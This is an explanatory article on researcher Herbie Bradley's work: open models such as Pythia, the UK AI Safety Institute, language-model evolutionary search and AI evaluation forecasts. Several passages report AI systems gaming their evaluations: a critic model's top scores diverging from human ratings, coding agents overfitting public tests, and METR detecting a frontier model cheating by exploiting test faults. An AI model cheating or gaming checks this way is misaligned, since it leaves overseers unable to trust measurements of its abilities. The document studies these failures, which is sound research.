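# Herbie Bradley on open-weight models, compute governance and evaluation science

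## Who is Herbie Bradley, and what did he do in open research and in government?

Herbie Bradley is a machine-learning researcher and a writer on AI policy. In 2022 and 2023 he worked on language models at EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that trained and released open models, and at its offshoot CarperAI. He then spent a little over a year in the UK government, first in the Frontier AI Taskforce and later in its successor, the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Since leaving in October 2024 he has worked as an independent policy adviser and started a blog, AI Pathways.

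A few terms recur throughout his work. A language model learns to predict text by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or publish them as an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. People usually modify such a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset to add or change abilities. Training and running a model both take compute, meaning chips and processing time. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves.

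Herbie Bradley helped to publish models for anyone to study, and then helped a government work out how to test the most capable ones. Both kinds of work bear on the risks of releasing weights. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight AI, developers cannot recall a model after release, and users can get round its safeguards by fine-tuning it.

### Climate chemistry first

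Bradley writes on his personal website that his earliest research was on synthetic data for GANs (generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake examples and a second learns to tell them from real ones). He then worked on climate science. The AI4ER CDT, a Cambridge doctoral centre for AI and environmental risk, lists him on its *Climate and air quality* page as a student in the chemistry department, with a project on emulating chemical mechanisms inside climate models. He later moved to the engineering department and began working on language models.

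Bradley's climate work dealt with atmospheric chemistry models, which track the concentrations of many chemical species by solving a large system of differential equations. Solving them is slow, so in *Transformers for Fast Emulation of Atmospheric Chemistry Box Models*, Bradley, Abraham and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the solver's output instead. They ran an existing simulation of a single grid cell, with about 80 species and 200 reactions, 5,000 times from different starting conditions. Each run covered three simulated days. On those runs they trained a time-series version of the transformer, the design that also underlies language models. It forecast the concentrations about 8% better than comparable methods.

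The simulations had taken about 30 minutes on a 32-core processor, while the network made its predictions for the same data in about 20 seconds on a graphics chip, roughly ninety times faster but on different hardware. In the abstract of *Transformers for Fast Emulation*, the team put the speedup over a numerical solver at more than a hundredfold. A whole climate model would gain much less. By the team's own figure, the chemistry solver takes up 10% of the running time of UKESM1, the British Earth system model they were targeting, so even an instantaneous solver would cut the total by only a tenth. The team also accepted some loss of accuracy and left extending the work from one cell to the whole globe for later. Training a model that needs less compute on the outputs of one that needs more is also the idea behind distillation, which matters a good deal in Bradley's later writing about AI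 progress.

### EleutherAI, CarperAI and Pythia

By 2022 Bradley was at EleutherAI, whose members had already produced open models such as GPT-NeoX-20B. They did much of their talking on a public Discord server, and he co-wrote a paper about this way of working, known for short as "Science in the Open". At CarperAI he supervised volunteers who built OpenELM, a framework that combines evolutionary algorithms with language models.

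The best-known result of these years is Pythia. An ordinary open-weight release provides the finished model but very little about how it was trained. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) also released a detailed record of training. They trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and then trained all eight again on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates, for a total of 16 models. Within each set, every model was trained on the same text in the same order. The team saved 154 copies of each model, called checkpoints, with one at the start, ten during the first 512 training steps, and one after every thousand steps to the end. Among the other model families they surveyed, GPT-Neo had the most checkpoints, with 30. They also published the code and a tool that reconstructs exactly which text a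 model was trained on at each step.

Pythia lets researchers test whether the pronouns in the training text make a model sexist, because they can resume training from an earlier point and change only the pronouns. Comparing two finished models from different developers would not settle the question, since the data, the architecture and the order of the text all differ. The team took four of the Pythia models with 7% of training left and resumed with the same text in the same order, but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. On a test called WinoBias, all four then made fewer stereotyped choices about who holds which job, and the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from a stereotyped lean to the opposite one.

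I would trust the method here further than the size of the effect.

 

The team used two bias tests, neither of which was designed for models of this kind. The second test's scores varied erratically, and Biderman and colleagues left open whether the models or the test caused this.

The other two case studies also depend on the checkpoints and the known data order. In the first, models memorised text at a steady average rate throughout training, though several members of the team had expected them to memorise later text more readily. The team tested this by giving the models the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each training passage and checking whether they reproduced the next 32 exactly. A developer therefore cannot keep a model from memorising private text by choosing when to show it. The team still advised putting sensitive text first, because the developer may then notice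 the problem in time to stop the run. In the last study, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions whose key terms had appeared more often in their data about 45% of the way through training. The team could not have dated this change from the finished models alone. Smaller models largely lacked the pattern.

Outside researchers have used the Pythia suite. *Hidden Holes* (2024), a paper on the topology of language models, uses it to study models across training stages and sizes. But Pythia is a limited guide to frontier models, because its largest model was small compared with the 175- and 176-billion-parameter models in the team's own survey, and the team prioritized consistency over performance. Stability AI provided the compute, so this public research depended on a private company. Bradley is fourth of thirteen authors on the Pythia paper, and his funding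 came from the environmental-risk doctoral centre he had joined to work on climate.

Bradley's support for openness left room for restrictions on commercial use. In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) proposed a national public trust that would collect training data and license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. The money would go to funds for artists and others whose work the models draw on. They did not aim the restriction at research.

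### From the Taskforce to AISI

Bradley entered government in the summer of 2023, when the Taskforce was only weeks or months old. *The AI Safety Institute Network*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives two dates for the Taskforce's beginnings, 24 April and 18 June 2023, and puts the British institute's funding at £100 million. The government turned the Taskforce into AISI in November 2023 and launched the institute at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. An early job notice, *Jobs at the AI Safety Institute*, describes AISI's mission as being to "minimise surprise" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. *Research Engineer*, a job advert from DSIT, the science ministry that houses AISI, describes a staff of senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, startups and government, along with professors from Oxford and Cambridge.

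Much of the work at that stage was setting up teams. Vacancies listed on WiredGov in January 2024 included a lead for "loss of control" evaluations, whose team would test whether models could copy or improve themselves without supervision. Another lead would study how well the safeguards on frontier models stood up to attack.

In a single sentence on his website, Bradley says he helped to build the team, advised on AI policy, helped organise the Bletchley summit and did research on evaluations for frontier AI. His account does not separate his contribution from his colleagues'. He left in October 2024, about four months before the institute was renamed the AI Security Institute. A note in Irving's *Why I joined AISI* gives the date of the change as 14 February 2025.

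AISI, the institute he left, has since grown into a large research body. It reports more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public compute. It tests leading models before and after release, briefs ministers and allied governments, and studies ways to make models safer. It also gives away some of its evaluation software, including the Inspect toolkit, and in June 2026 it announced that it was open-sourcing more of the research stack behind its tests. It has no regulatory role. The Centre for Future Generations lists AISI's functions as research, standards and international coordination, while it includes regulation among those of the EU's AI Office. AISI describes its early access to models as part of its collaboration with companies.

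### Hiring experts into a government

Bradley's time at AISI bears most directly on state capacity, a government's ability to hire experts and act. He discussed the subject with Anastasia Bektimirova in *The Codemakers*, an interview that The Entrepreneurs Network published on 31 January 2025.

Civil service rules on recruitment and pay suit people who want a civil service career, and few machine-learning researchers do. In *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, describes how AISI came to it in 2024 wanting to recruit some of the most sought-after people in their fields. The two worked out a special process. In return for the latitude, the Commission publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts, and it has since extended the approach to other organisations. AISI's job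 advert *Research Director* also placed the post outside the civil service's ordinary pay framework for digital roles, and gave the usual range for senior technical staff as £105,000 to £145,000.

The fullest insider account is *Reflections on AISI* (2026) by Geoffrey Irving, who had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. He started at AISI in April 2024 and overlapped with Bradley for about six months. Irving writes that friction with the rest of government has in many ways lessened, and explains that a team that uses unusual freedom to produce results gets more freedom. As an example of influence, he says that within days of arriving he was checking the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies. This fits Bradley's description of a job that combined research and policy advice.

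Irving also came to share an assumption behind Bradley's career, that valuable research can be done outside AI companies. When he joined, he thought most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside those companies because of their scale and access to the best models. He now calls this "a bad take". He argues that some work does need a company's access, but that safety teams inside companies tend to settle on a narrow range of strategies, and independent groups can try others. Pythia is a modest example, since a group largely outside the big laboratories built it to answer questions that researchers could not answer with the existing public models.

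Irving is not a neutral witness, because he was recruiting his own successor in the same essay. He also says that much of AISI's influence happens out of sight, where nobody else can check it. His account has some outside support. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute as a blueprint for other governments, and in May 2026 the Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules with some similarities to the British approach. Rishi Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, told the reporters that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

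Keeping experts is a separate problem from hiring them. AISI asked applicants for the research director post to stay at least twelve months. Bradley stayed a little over a year. Irving left after about two years, for family reasons, and by June 2026, when Reed interviewed him, he was chief scientist of Resolution, a nonprofit he had co-founded. Two departures are weak evidence about an institute with a hundred technical staff, but special pay and faster hiring do not by themselves show that a government can retain its experts' knowledge.

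### After government

Bradley now advises governments, think tanks and early-stage startups on how to steer AI development and anticipate its effects. On his website he also describes himself as a final-year doctoral student in engineering at Cambridge, researching how to improve the variety and quality of synthetic data generated by language models. In 2025 he co-organised a workshop on synthetic data at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. As of January 2026, his automatically compiled profile on Happenstance showed no new job and still listed him as a PhD researcher.

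Bradley's policy writing dates mostly from 2025. It includes *The Great Refactor*, in which he and Sastry asked the US government for $100 million to secure critical software, and the long essay "Glimpses of AI Progress". The essay appeared on AI Pathways, which he set up because he thought public awareness of where AI was heading lagged well behind what insiders privately agreed on. In *About AI Pathways*, he adds that he does not want to write only as a forecaster, because people are participants in this future and can shape it.

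## How do his methods for evolutionary search with language models work?

Bradley's work on evolutionary search builds on *Evolution through Large Models* (2022) by Lehman, Jain and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI. They started from genetic programming, which develops software by repeatedly altering some programs in a set, running the altered versions and keeping those that score well. These alterations, called mutations, are traditionally random. Random changes to code seldom help, because one wrong symbol can stop a program from running and many improvements need several changes at once.

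Lehman and colleagues replaced random mutation with a language model trained on edits that human programmers had made. They tested it on a short function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. They planted up to five bugs in the function, four misnamed variables and a wrong divisor, and measured how often a single mutation fixed them all. With all five bugs present, random mutation failed in all 100,000 attempts, while the 300-million-parameter model sometimes succeeded. The test suits a language model well, since four of the bugs are the same mistake, but it shows why a model trained on human edits can make several related changes at once.

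### One winner per cell

Better mutation leaves open which programs to keep. A search that keeps only the top scorers tends to settle early on one or a few similar solutions. Lehman and colleagues therefore used quality-diversity search, which looks for many different good solutions instead of one best solution. They chose an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) set out in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user picks a measure of quality, such as a robot's speed, and a few features, such as its height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges gives a grid of cells, one for each type of solution. The algorithm then works as follows:

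1. Create some starting solutions, measure them, and put each in the cell that matches its features.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a changed copy of the solution in it.
3. Measure the copy's quality and features.
4. If the copy's cell is empty, or the copy is better than the occupant, put the copy there. Otherwise discard it.
5. Go back to step 2 until the time or compute runs out.

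The copy may land in a different cell from its parent. For example, a change to a tall, heavy robot may produce the best short, light one. Mouret and Clune point to an experiment in which searching all the cells together gave better results in each cell than searching them one at a time. Some cells may stay empty because no such solution can exist or the search never finds it.

In their main experiment, Lehman and colleagues evolved Python programs that build two-dimensional robots out of masses and springs. They measured a robot's quality by how far it travelled in simulation. They also divided height, width and mass into twelve ranges each, which made a grid of 1,728 cells. Each run started from one crude hand-written robot and tested about a million edits. With most of the starting designs, the search eventually filled nearly the whole grid.

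The team evolved the robots to create synthetic training data in a field where the model had seen none. They trained new models on up to 280,000 of the evolved programs, and these models produced robots about as good and as varied as those in the data. A stricter selection of 95,000 programs was less varied but better on average, and so were the robots from models trained on it. The team also excluded every robot descended from one of the starting designs. Those robots scored well on flat ground by exploiting chaotic motion, and in early trials including them harmed the later training.

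### OpenELM and the diff models

OpenAI had not released the editing model. At CarperAI, where Bradley supervised the volunteers, the team set out to build an open version of the whole method. Their Python library, *OpenELM*, has four main parts. An environment defines how to create, change and score candidates in a given domain, a search algorithm selects which to keep, a mutation model calls the language model, and a top-level program runs the search. The library includes three versions of MAP-Elites and a simple genetic algorithm for comparison. Users with little compute can run it in a hosted notebook or pay for access to a commercial model. A sandbox isolates the generated code, which may be unsafe to run.

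The library's five test domains are the robots, images drawn by code, programming puzzles, prompts for language models, and poetry. In the puzzle domain, a search can evolve the problems along with their solutions.

OpenELM can produce new candidates by instructing a model to change an old one, by using a specialised editing model, or by crossover. For crossover, the program puts several existing candidates into a prompt and the language model writes another of the same kind. *Language Model Crossover* (2023), by Meyerson, Bradley and colleagues, used OpenELM to apply crossover to the robot programs and found that more examples in the prompt generally helped.

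The specialised editing models are called diff models, after the diff, the standard format for recording which lines of a file to add or delete. A diff model takes a file and a commit message, a programmer's short description of a change, and outputs the edit. CarperAI's *Diff Models* (2023) announced three of them, with 350 million, 2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The team fine-tuned CodeGen, a family of code models from Salesforce, on 19 million commits in 22 languages, or about 1.1 billion tokens. The commits came from GitHub projects with at least 100 stars and permissive licences.

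If a model learns to predict the whole record, much of its training goes into reproducing the original file and the message, which the user will supply anyway. The team instead trained the models to predict only the edit, which roughly doubled their results on a set of 1,000 Python bugs. The largest model still fixed only 4.8% of the bugs, about three more than the CodeGen model it came from, which fixed 4.5%. The smallest did slightly worse than its CodeGen original. The test required an exact match with the reference fix, so it counted correct repairs written differently as failures. Still, the results give little reason to prefer a diff model to an ordinary code model.

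Half of the files were too long for the models to process, so in another experiment the team cut each file down to the lines around the change. This doubled the training text but made the model significantly worse, probably because an edit often depends on code elsewhere in the file. In its *Diff-Codegen-6B v2 Model Card*, CarperAI calls the largest model an experimental research artifact and advises against commercial use. Lehman and colleagues had found in 2022 that general models with suitable prompts were better than their own diff model at fixing the four-bit function, and Bradley's next project relied on prompting.

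### A language model as critic

In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (QDAIF, 2023), Bradley and his co-authors also used language models to evaluate the text, because no simple formula measures how good or frightening a story is in the way a simulator measures how far a robot walks. Bradley built the poetry experiments and the underlying library, and Andrew Dai built the experiments on opinions and stories.

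The search for opinions and stories starts from three hand-written examples and produces new texts by crossover. The program then asks a separate model, fine-tuned to follow instructions, whether each text is a good one on the requested topic and whether, for example, its sentiment is positive or negative. It uses the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. A high probability of "yes" to the first question means high quality, and the balance between "positive" and "negative" gives the text's place on the diversity axis. The team divided this axis into 20 cells and made them narrower towards the ends, because equal steps in the model's probabilities did not correspond to equal changes in how a text reads.

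The QD score sums up a whole grid. It adds the quality of the best text in each cell and counts an empty cell as zero, so with 20 cells and a top quality of 1 the maximum is 20. Suppose that the topic is cycling to work and the grid has only three cells, for negative, neutral and positive opinions. With invented numbers, a search might begin like this:

| Step | New text | Negative cell | Neutral cell | Positive cell | QD score |
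|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Two seed texts | 0.60 | 0.50 | empty | 1.10 |
| 1 | Positive, quality 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.50 |
| 2 | Negative, quality 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| 3 | Negative, quality 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.60 |

The text in step 1 is the worst so far, but the program keeps it because the positive cell is empty. The text in step 3 is better than the neutral and positive texts, but the program discards it because the negative cell already holds a better one. A search that kept the three best texts of any type would end with 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, all negative, and a QD score of 0.70.

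The experiments generated opinions about eating vegetables and plant-based food, and short stories about a spy and a politician. The team sorted the stories by genre, from romance to horror, by ending, from happy to tragic, or by both on a ten-by-ten grid. They ran each method five times, for 2,000 iterations each time. QDAIF had a significantly higher QD score than four simpler methods: repeating one prompt with the same three examples, shuffling those examples, drawing examples from everything generated so far, and drawing them from the 100 highest-quality texts. The last method, which searched only for quality, did not significantly beat the repeated prompt.

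The team also tested a method that others had used to build varied training data, which rejects any text whose wording overlaps too much with earlier texts. It reached more cells than several simpler methods but had low QD scores, which improved a good deal once the team added a quality filter. This matters for anyone making synthetic data, because texts can differ in wording and still be poor.

For poetry, GPT-4 rewrote a chosen poem in a different genre and tone, rated the result from 1 to 10, and assigned it to one of five genres and one of five tones. After 200 iterations, QDAIF scored 130 out of 250, against 76 for 200 separately generated poems and 99 for rewriting one seed poem repeatedly. But it left some cells empty, including limericks. The team then added a randomly chosen genre and tone to each rewriting request. This version only equalled the score from asking GPT-4 directly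 for a good poem of a random genre and tone, without evolution, although it did better with an older version of GPT-4. If a user can list the cells in advance and the model can write what is requested for each, evolution adds little to the score. Bradley and his co-authors also valued rewriting because a new poem keeps some of its parent's imagery, which gives users finer control.

### Gaming the critic

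The model that guides the search in QDAIF also supplies the QD score, so QDAIF has an advantage over methods that do not optimize for that score. MAP-Elites amplifies the model's scoring errors because it keeps only the highest-scoring text in each cell. If the model wrongly gives a bad text 0.99, a good text scored 0.90 cannot replace it.

Bradley and his co-authors suspected that this was happening. They asked six people to rate texts on a five-point scale without knowing which method had produced them, with two people reading each text. Human ratings generally rose with the evaluator model's scores, but the relationship broke down among texts that the model scored between 0.995 and 1. Searches that began from model-written texts and searches that began from hand-written examples had comparable QD scores when these were computed from the evaluator's ratings. When computed from human ratings,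 the QD score was 0.383 for the model-written start and 0.772 for the hand-written one. When the team used a writing model with 70 billion parameters instead of 13 billion, people's average rating of the stories rose from 3.43 to 4.03, but the QD score based on the evaluator's ratings did not rise.

The evaluator was better at categorizing texts than at grading them. It agreed with a human rater about a text's category 73% of the time, as often as two human raters agreed with each other. When both humans had chosen the same category, the evaluator agreed with them 82% of the time.

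The human ratings are much less favourable to QDAIF than the model's own scores. QDAIF's human QD score was 0.772, close to the repeated prompt's 0.767, and people gave the repeated prompt's texts a higher average rating, 4.13 against 3.90. The other three methods scored between 0.606 and 0.696 on the human QD score. Co-authors and colleagues did the rating, using fifteen texts per method. The study also sorted texts into three categories instead of twenty cells, which was too coarse to capture QDAIF's main strength. It supports the claim that QDAIF produces a varied set of decent texts, but it does not show a clear gain over a well-chosen prompt.

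An evaluator may also share the writer's preferences, and in the poetry experiment GPT-4 both wrote and judged the poems. When the team used the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as the writer, QDAIF's lead grew, so the result does not depend on GPT-4 grading its own poems. It may still depend on GPT-4's preferences, since the human study covered only opinions and stories. Bradley and his co-authors suggested training evaluators to detect manipulative texts, or combining several models in the hope that they make different mistakes. They are less likely to do so if they were trained on much the same text.

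People also still have to choose what kind of variety they want. When the team asked for stories that varied in whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many of the results neglected how the two characters interacted.

### Evolutionary search since 2025

The best-known later work, none of it Bradley's, concentrates on problems where a program can check the answer, which fits his later claim that models master what can be measured. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, has language models propose changes, runs the results and builds on the best of them. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve's developers named MAP-Elites as an inspiration but gave few details, and that OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation, fills them in with a grid much like the one above. OpenELM and QDAIF also draw on MAP-Elites, so the resemblance does not show that AlphaEvolve drew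 on either of them.

Mathematicians have used these systems to look for new constructions. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner mostly used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that search for constructions efficiently, rather than to evolve the constructions themselves. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used a system based on OpenEvolve to find grids of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible and no forbidden pattern. Open versions have also become competitive. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

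Running the programs does not fully remove the worry about a biased evaluator, though *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) argues that it does. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied 121 runs of four such systems on 16 tasks. They rescored the winning programs for programming contest problems with hidden tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted to the public tests on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, a program from the ShinkaEvolve system had improved on the public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden one.

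Pelleriti and colleagues also found that the searches often repeated themselves. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, and this share grew as the search went on in 118 of the 121 runs. The most common type of edit only changed numbers in an existing program. On the mathematical tasks, the team took 15 programs from partway through a run and tuned their numbers with a standard optimiser, using 24 trials each. Thirteen of them then matched or beat the best program from the whole run. Much of the later searching therefore did work that an optimiser could do with less computation.

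*RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves methods for retrieving documents, measures variety with a grid arranged by code length and by how much a program's text differs from the others. Such a grid can treat a reworded or retuned program as a new type even if it contains no new idea. QDAIF took meaning into account, but relied on a model's opinion to judge it.

By late 2026 some researchers were also giving up the fixed loop. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), an AI agent runs the search itself, and the system periodically clears the agent's working context, partly to help it find new ideas. A separate program still scores the results.

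## What does he say about AI evaluations and the pace of progress?

An evolutionary search can only improve what its user can score. Bradley made a similar point about AI in general in *Glimpses of AI Progress* (March 2025), the first of two planned essays on where the technology was heading. He sums it up as "the model does the eval". Once researchers can measure an ability robustly, they can turn the measure into a benchmark and train models to do well on it. Models stay poor at things people struggle to define, such as writing fiction at the level of the top 0.1%. He adds that more capable models make evaluations easier to build, so the range of trainable abilities should widen.

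### From a measure to an ability

He is referring to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. A reward is verifiable when a program can check the result, for instance by running tests on code. Bradley points to DeepSeek's r1, a reasoning model whose developers published their method. Rewards for correct final answers were enough to teach it to form hypotheses, check its work and backtrack after mistakes. Earlier researchers had often graded every step of the reasoning instead, which Bradley thinks was wrong because models have different strengths from people and may need a different route to the answer.

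Few tasks can be checked both easily and exactly. Bradley says developers can often make do with what he calls pseudo-verifiers, which combine specialised models, rules of thumb and format requirements into an approximate score. He gives legal writing and web browsing as examples. Developers can also build realistic imitations of the few programs in which most office work happens, such as email and word processors.

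He also expects some reasoning habits to spread to tasks that nobody scored in training. His example is that r1 reasons in a similar way when asked for a story, although he says DeepSeek clearly did not use reinforcement learning to teach it to write stories. A commenter pointed out that DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning from human feedback on open-ended tasks, which makes the example much weaker.

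Bradley warns that developers can over-optimise for a proxy, so that the score rises while real performance falls, and that a language model used as the only judge, with nothing to ground its verdicts, "will usually fail to scale". He had seen the problem on a small scale in QDAIF, where the evaluator's highest scores stopped matching people's ratings. It has since affected the measurement of frontier models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden strategies. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the model could handle tasks that take a person about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating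 counted as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

A good measure is also not enough by itself. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* gives the example of MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems. Labs added similar material to their training data only after larger models had brought the problems within reach.

The other half of Bradley's claim, that models lag where measurement is hard, has held up well. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially on tasks that a program can check but did worse on tasks that needed judgment. One of the new tasks was to design AI evaluations, which bears directly on Bradley's idea that better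 models make evaluations easier to build. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so he may just have been early.

### Why benchmark scores are hard to predict

Developers can forecast fairly well how a model's error in predicting text will fall as they add compute. Its score on a particular test is much harder to forecast, but closer to what a government wants to know. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced part of the difficulty to how multiple-choice scores are calculated. Bradley was seventh of the paper's nine authors.

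Scoring one question takes four steps:

1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could have written.
2. Undo the logarithm to get the probability itself, p.
3. Divide p by the combined probability of all the options on offer. With three wrong options, this gives p / (p + q₁ + q₂ + q₃).
4. Give the model 1 for accuracy if the right option has the largest share, and 0 if it does not.

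The first two steps involve only the right answer. The wrong options enter at step 3, and most of the predictability goes with them. Suppose that two models answer the same question, with these invented probabilities:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right option | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Wrong options | 0.40, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 |
| All four options together | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Right option's share of the four | 0.375 | 0.50 |
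| Accuracy | 0 | 1 |

Both models assign the correct option a probability of 0.30, and the probability missing from each column is on text outside the options. Someone could predict this 0.30 perfectly and still not know that Model A fails and Model B succeeds.

To see how much this matters in practice at many levels of compute, the team used eight checkpoints from each of the eight Pythia sizes, along with models from the Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360 families. None of the models had more than 13 billion parameters. The team estimated compute as six times the parameter count times the number of training tokens. The twelve benchmarks included ARC (science questions), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and MMLU (exam-style questions in 57 subjects).

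For each question, the team calculated the correlation between a model family's scores and compute. On the harder ARC set, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability from step 1. Step 2 did not change rank correlations because it keeps the models in the same order. After step 3, only 40% of questions were above 0.75, and the share was even lower for accuracy. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns. The ranking of the measures from most to least predictable held in at least 82% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic the team checked.

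Averaging over many questions does not solve the problem, because shifts in probability between wrong options do not cancel out. The effect of each shift on accuracy depends on whether either option was close to overtaking the right one. The Brier score, which gives more credit for probabilities closer to a perfect answer, helps little because it also depends on the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question. They found that right and wrong options tend to gain probability together as compute grows. But at any given probability for the right option, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and the team left the forecasting to later work.

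The paper explains multiple-choice tests on small models. The same arithmetic does not apply to an agent that spends hours on a software project, because the agent does not choose from a list of answers. For agents, Bradley relied on a trend over time.

### His forecasts and the record

Bradley's forecasts use time horizons. In the essay's opening summary he describes a horizon as how long an agent can act on its own, but later he measures it by how long the task would take an expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also uses the second definition. The difference matters because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and runs each agent on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon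 is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%.

In March 2025 Bradley thought that agents averaged 80% reliability on "a broad sweep of 10 minute tasks". He put the task length at 30 minutes or more for software engineering, and longer still at 50% reliability. He expected "these time horizons" to reach about 8 to 12 hours by mid-2026 and "a full day by 2027", but did not specify whether he meant at 80% or 50% reliability. "A full day" presumably means 24 hours, since it comes after 8 to 12, and in his conclusion he expects "24h AI agents" for many common tasks "perhaps mid to late 2026". He drew on dozens of conversations with researchers at AI companies and on unreleased METR research, probably *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which came out the same month.

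The table shows METR's measurements since then. The 2025 figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from a forum comment, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. METR obtained them with an earlier, smaller set of tasks. The other figures come from Metavert.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 h | 49 min |
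| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 h | 70 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 h | 3.1 h |

His starting point for software was a little high, since GPT-5 had not reached 30 minutes at an 80% success rate five months later. METR's tasks aren't enough to judge his 10-minute figure for work in general. The accuracy of his mid-2026 forecast depends on the success rate used. At 50%, the early Mythos model had already exceeded his range, although the uncertainty runs from 8.5 to 55 hours and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The same model managed about three hours at 80%, which makes his forecast much too optimistic by that measure.

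Whether Bradley's forecast of a full day has come true also depends on the success rate used. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that figure is for a 50% success rate, the forecast came true early. In the table and in Metavert's other figures for 2026, the 80% horizon is usually four to ten times shorter than the 50% one, so a 40-hour week at 50% would correspond to 4 to 10 hours at 80%, well short of 24.

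Bradley's forecast was about common workplace tasks, and it looks less accurate when compared with real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the tasks that the company's researchers hand to agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimates that in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. So on OpenAI's research, agents fell short of even 50% at a quarter of the task length Bradley forecast for mid-2026. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, which helps to explain the gap between its results and OpenAI's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and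 none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

A reader of the essay asked whether Bradley had overfitted to a few months of progress. The reader argued that letting models think for longer had not been the focus six months before, and might not stay the main source of gains for more than a year or two. Bradley replied that existing methods could go very far, even producing automated researchers, given a lot of tedious work to get good data. He added that existing models would help people find any new approach, which would probably still need compute and data. The growth in horizons since then supports the first part of his reply. The second part is hard to test because almost any new approach would count in its favour.

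### Automated researchers

Bradley expected the leading companies to build their first "fully automated researcher prototypes" by the end of 2025. A system that attempted a whole research project and failed might count as a prototype, but no system could do a researcher's job by late 2026. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which Epoch asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments costing thousands of dollars. The test used only one human method, and a recent success is a demanding comparison. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which reports two case studies, also finds that progress on easily checked tasks has not carried over to open-ended ones. AISI's *Technical primer*, from November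 2026, describes agents that write code, run experiments and in some projects test their own ideas, while people set the priorities and judge the results.

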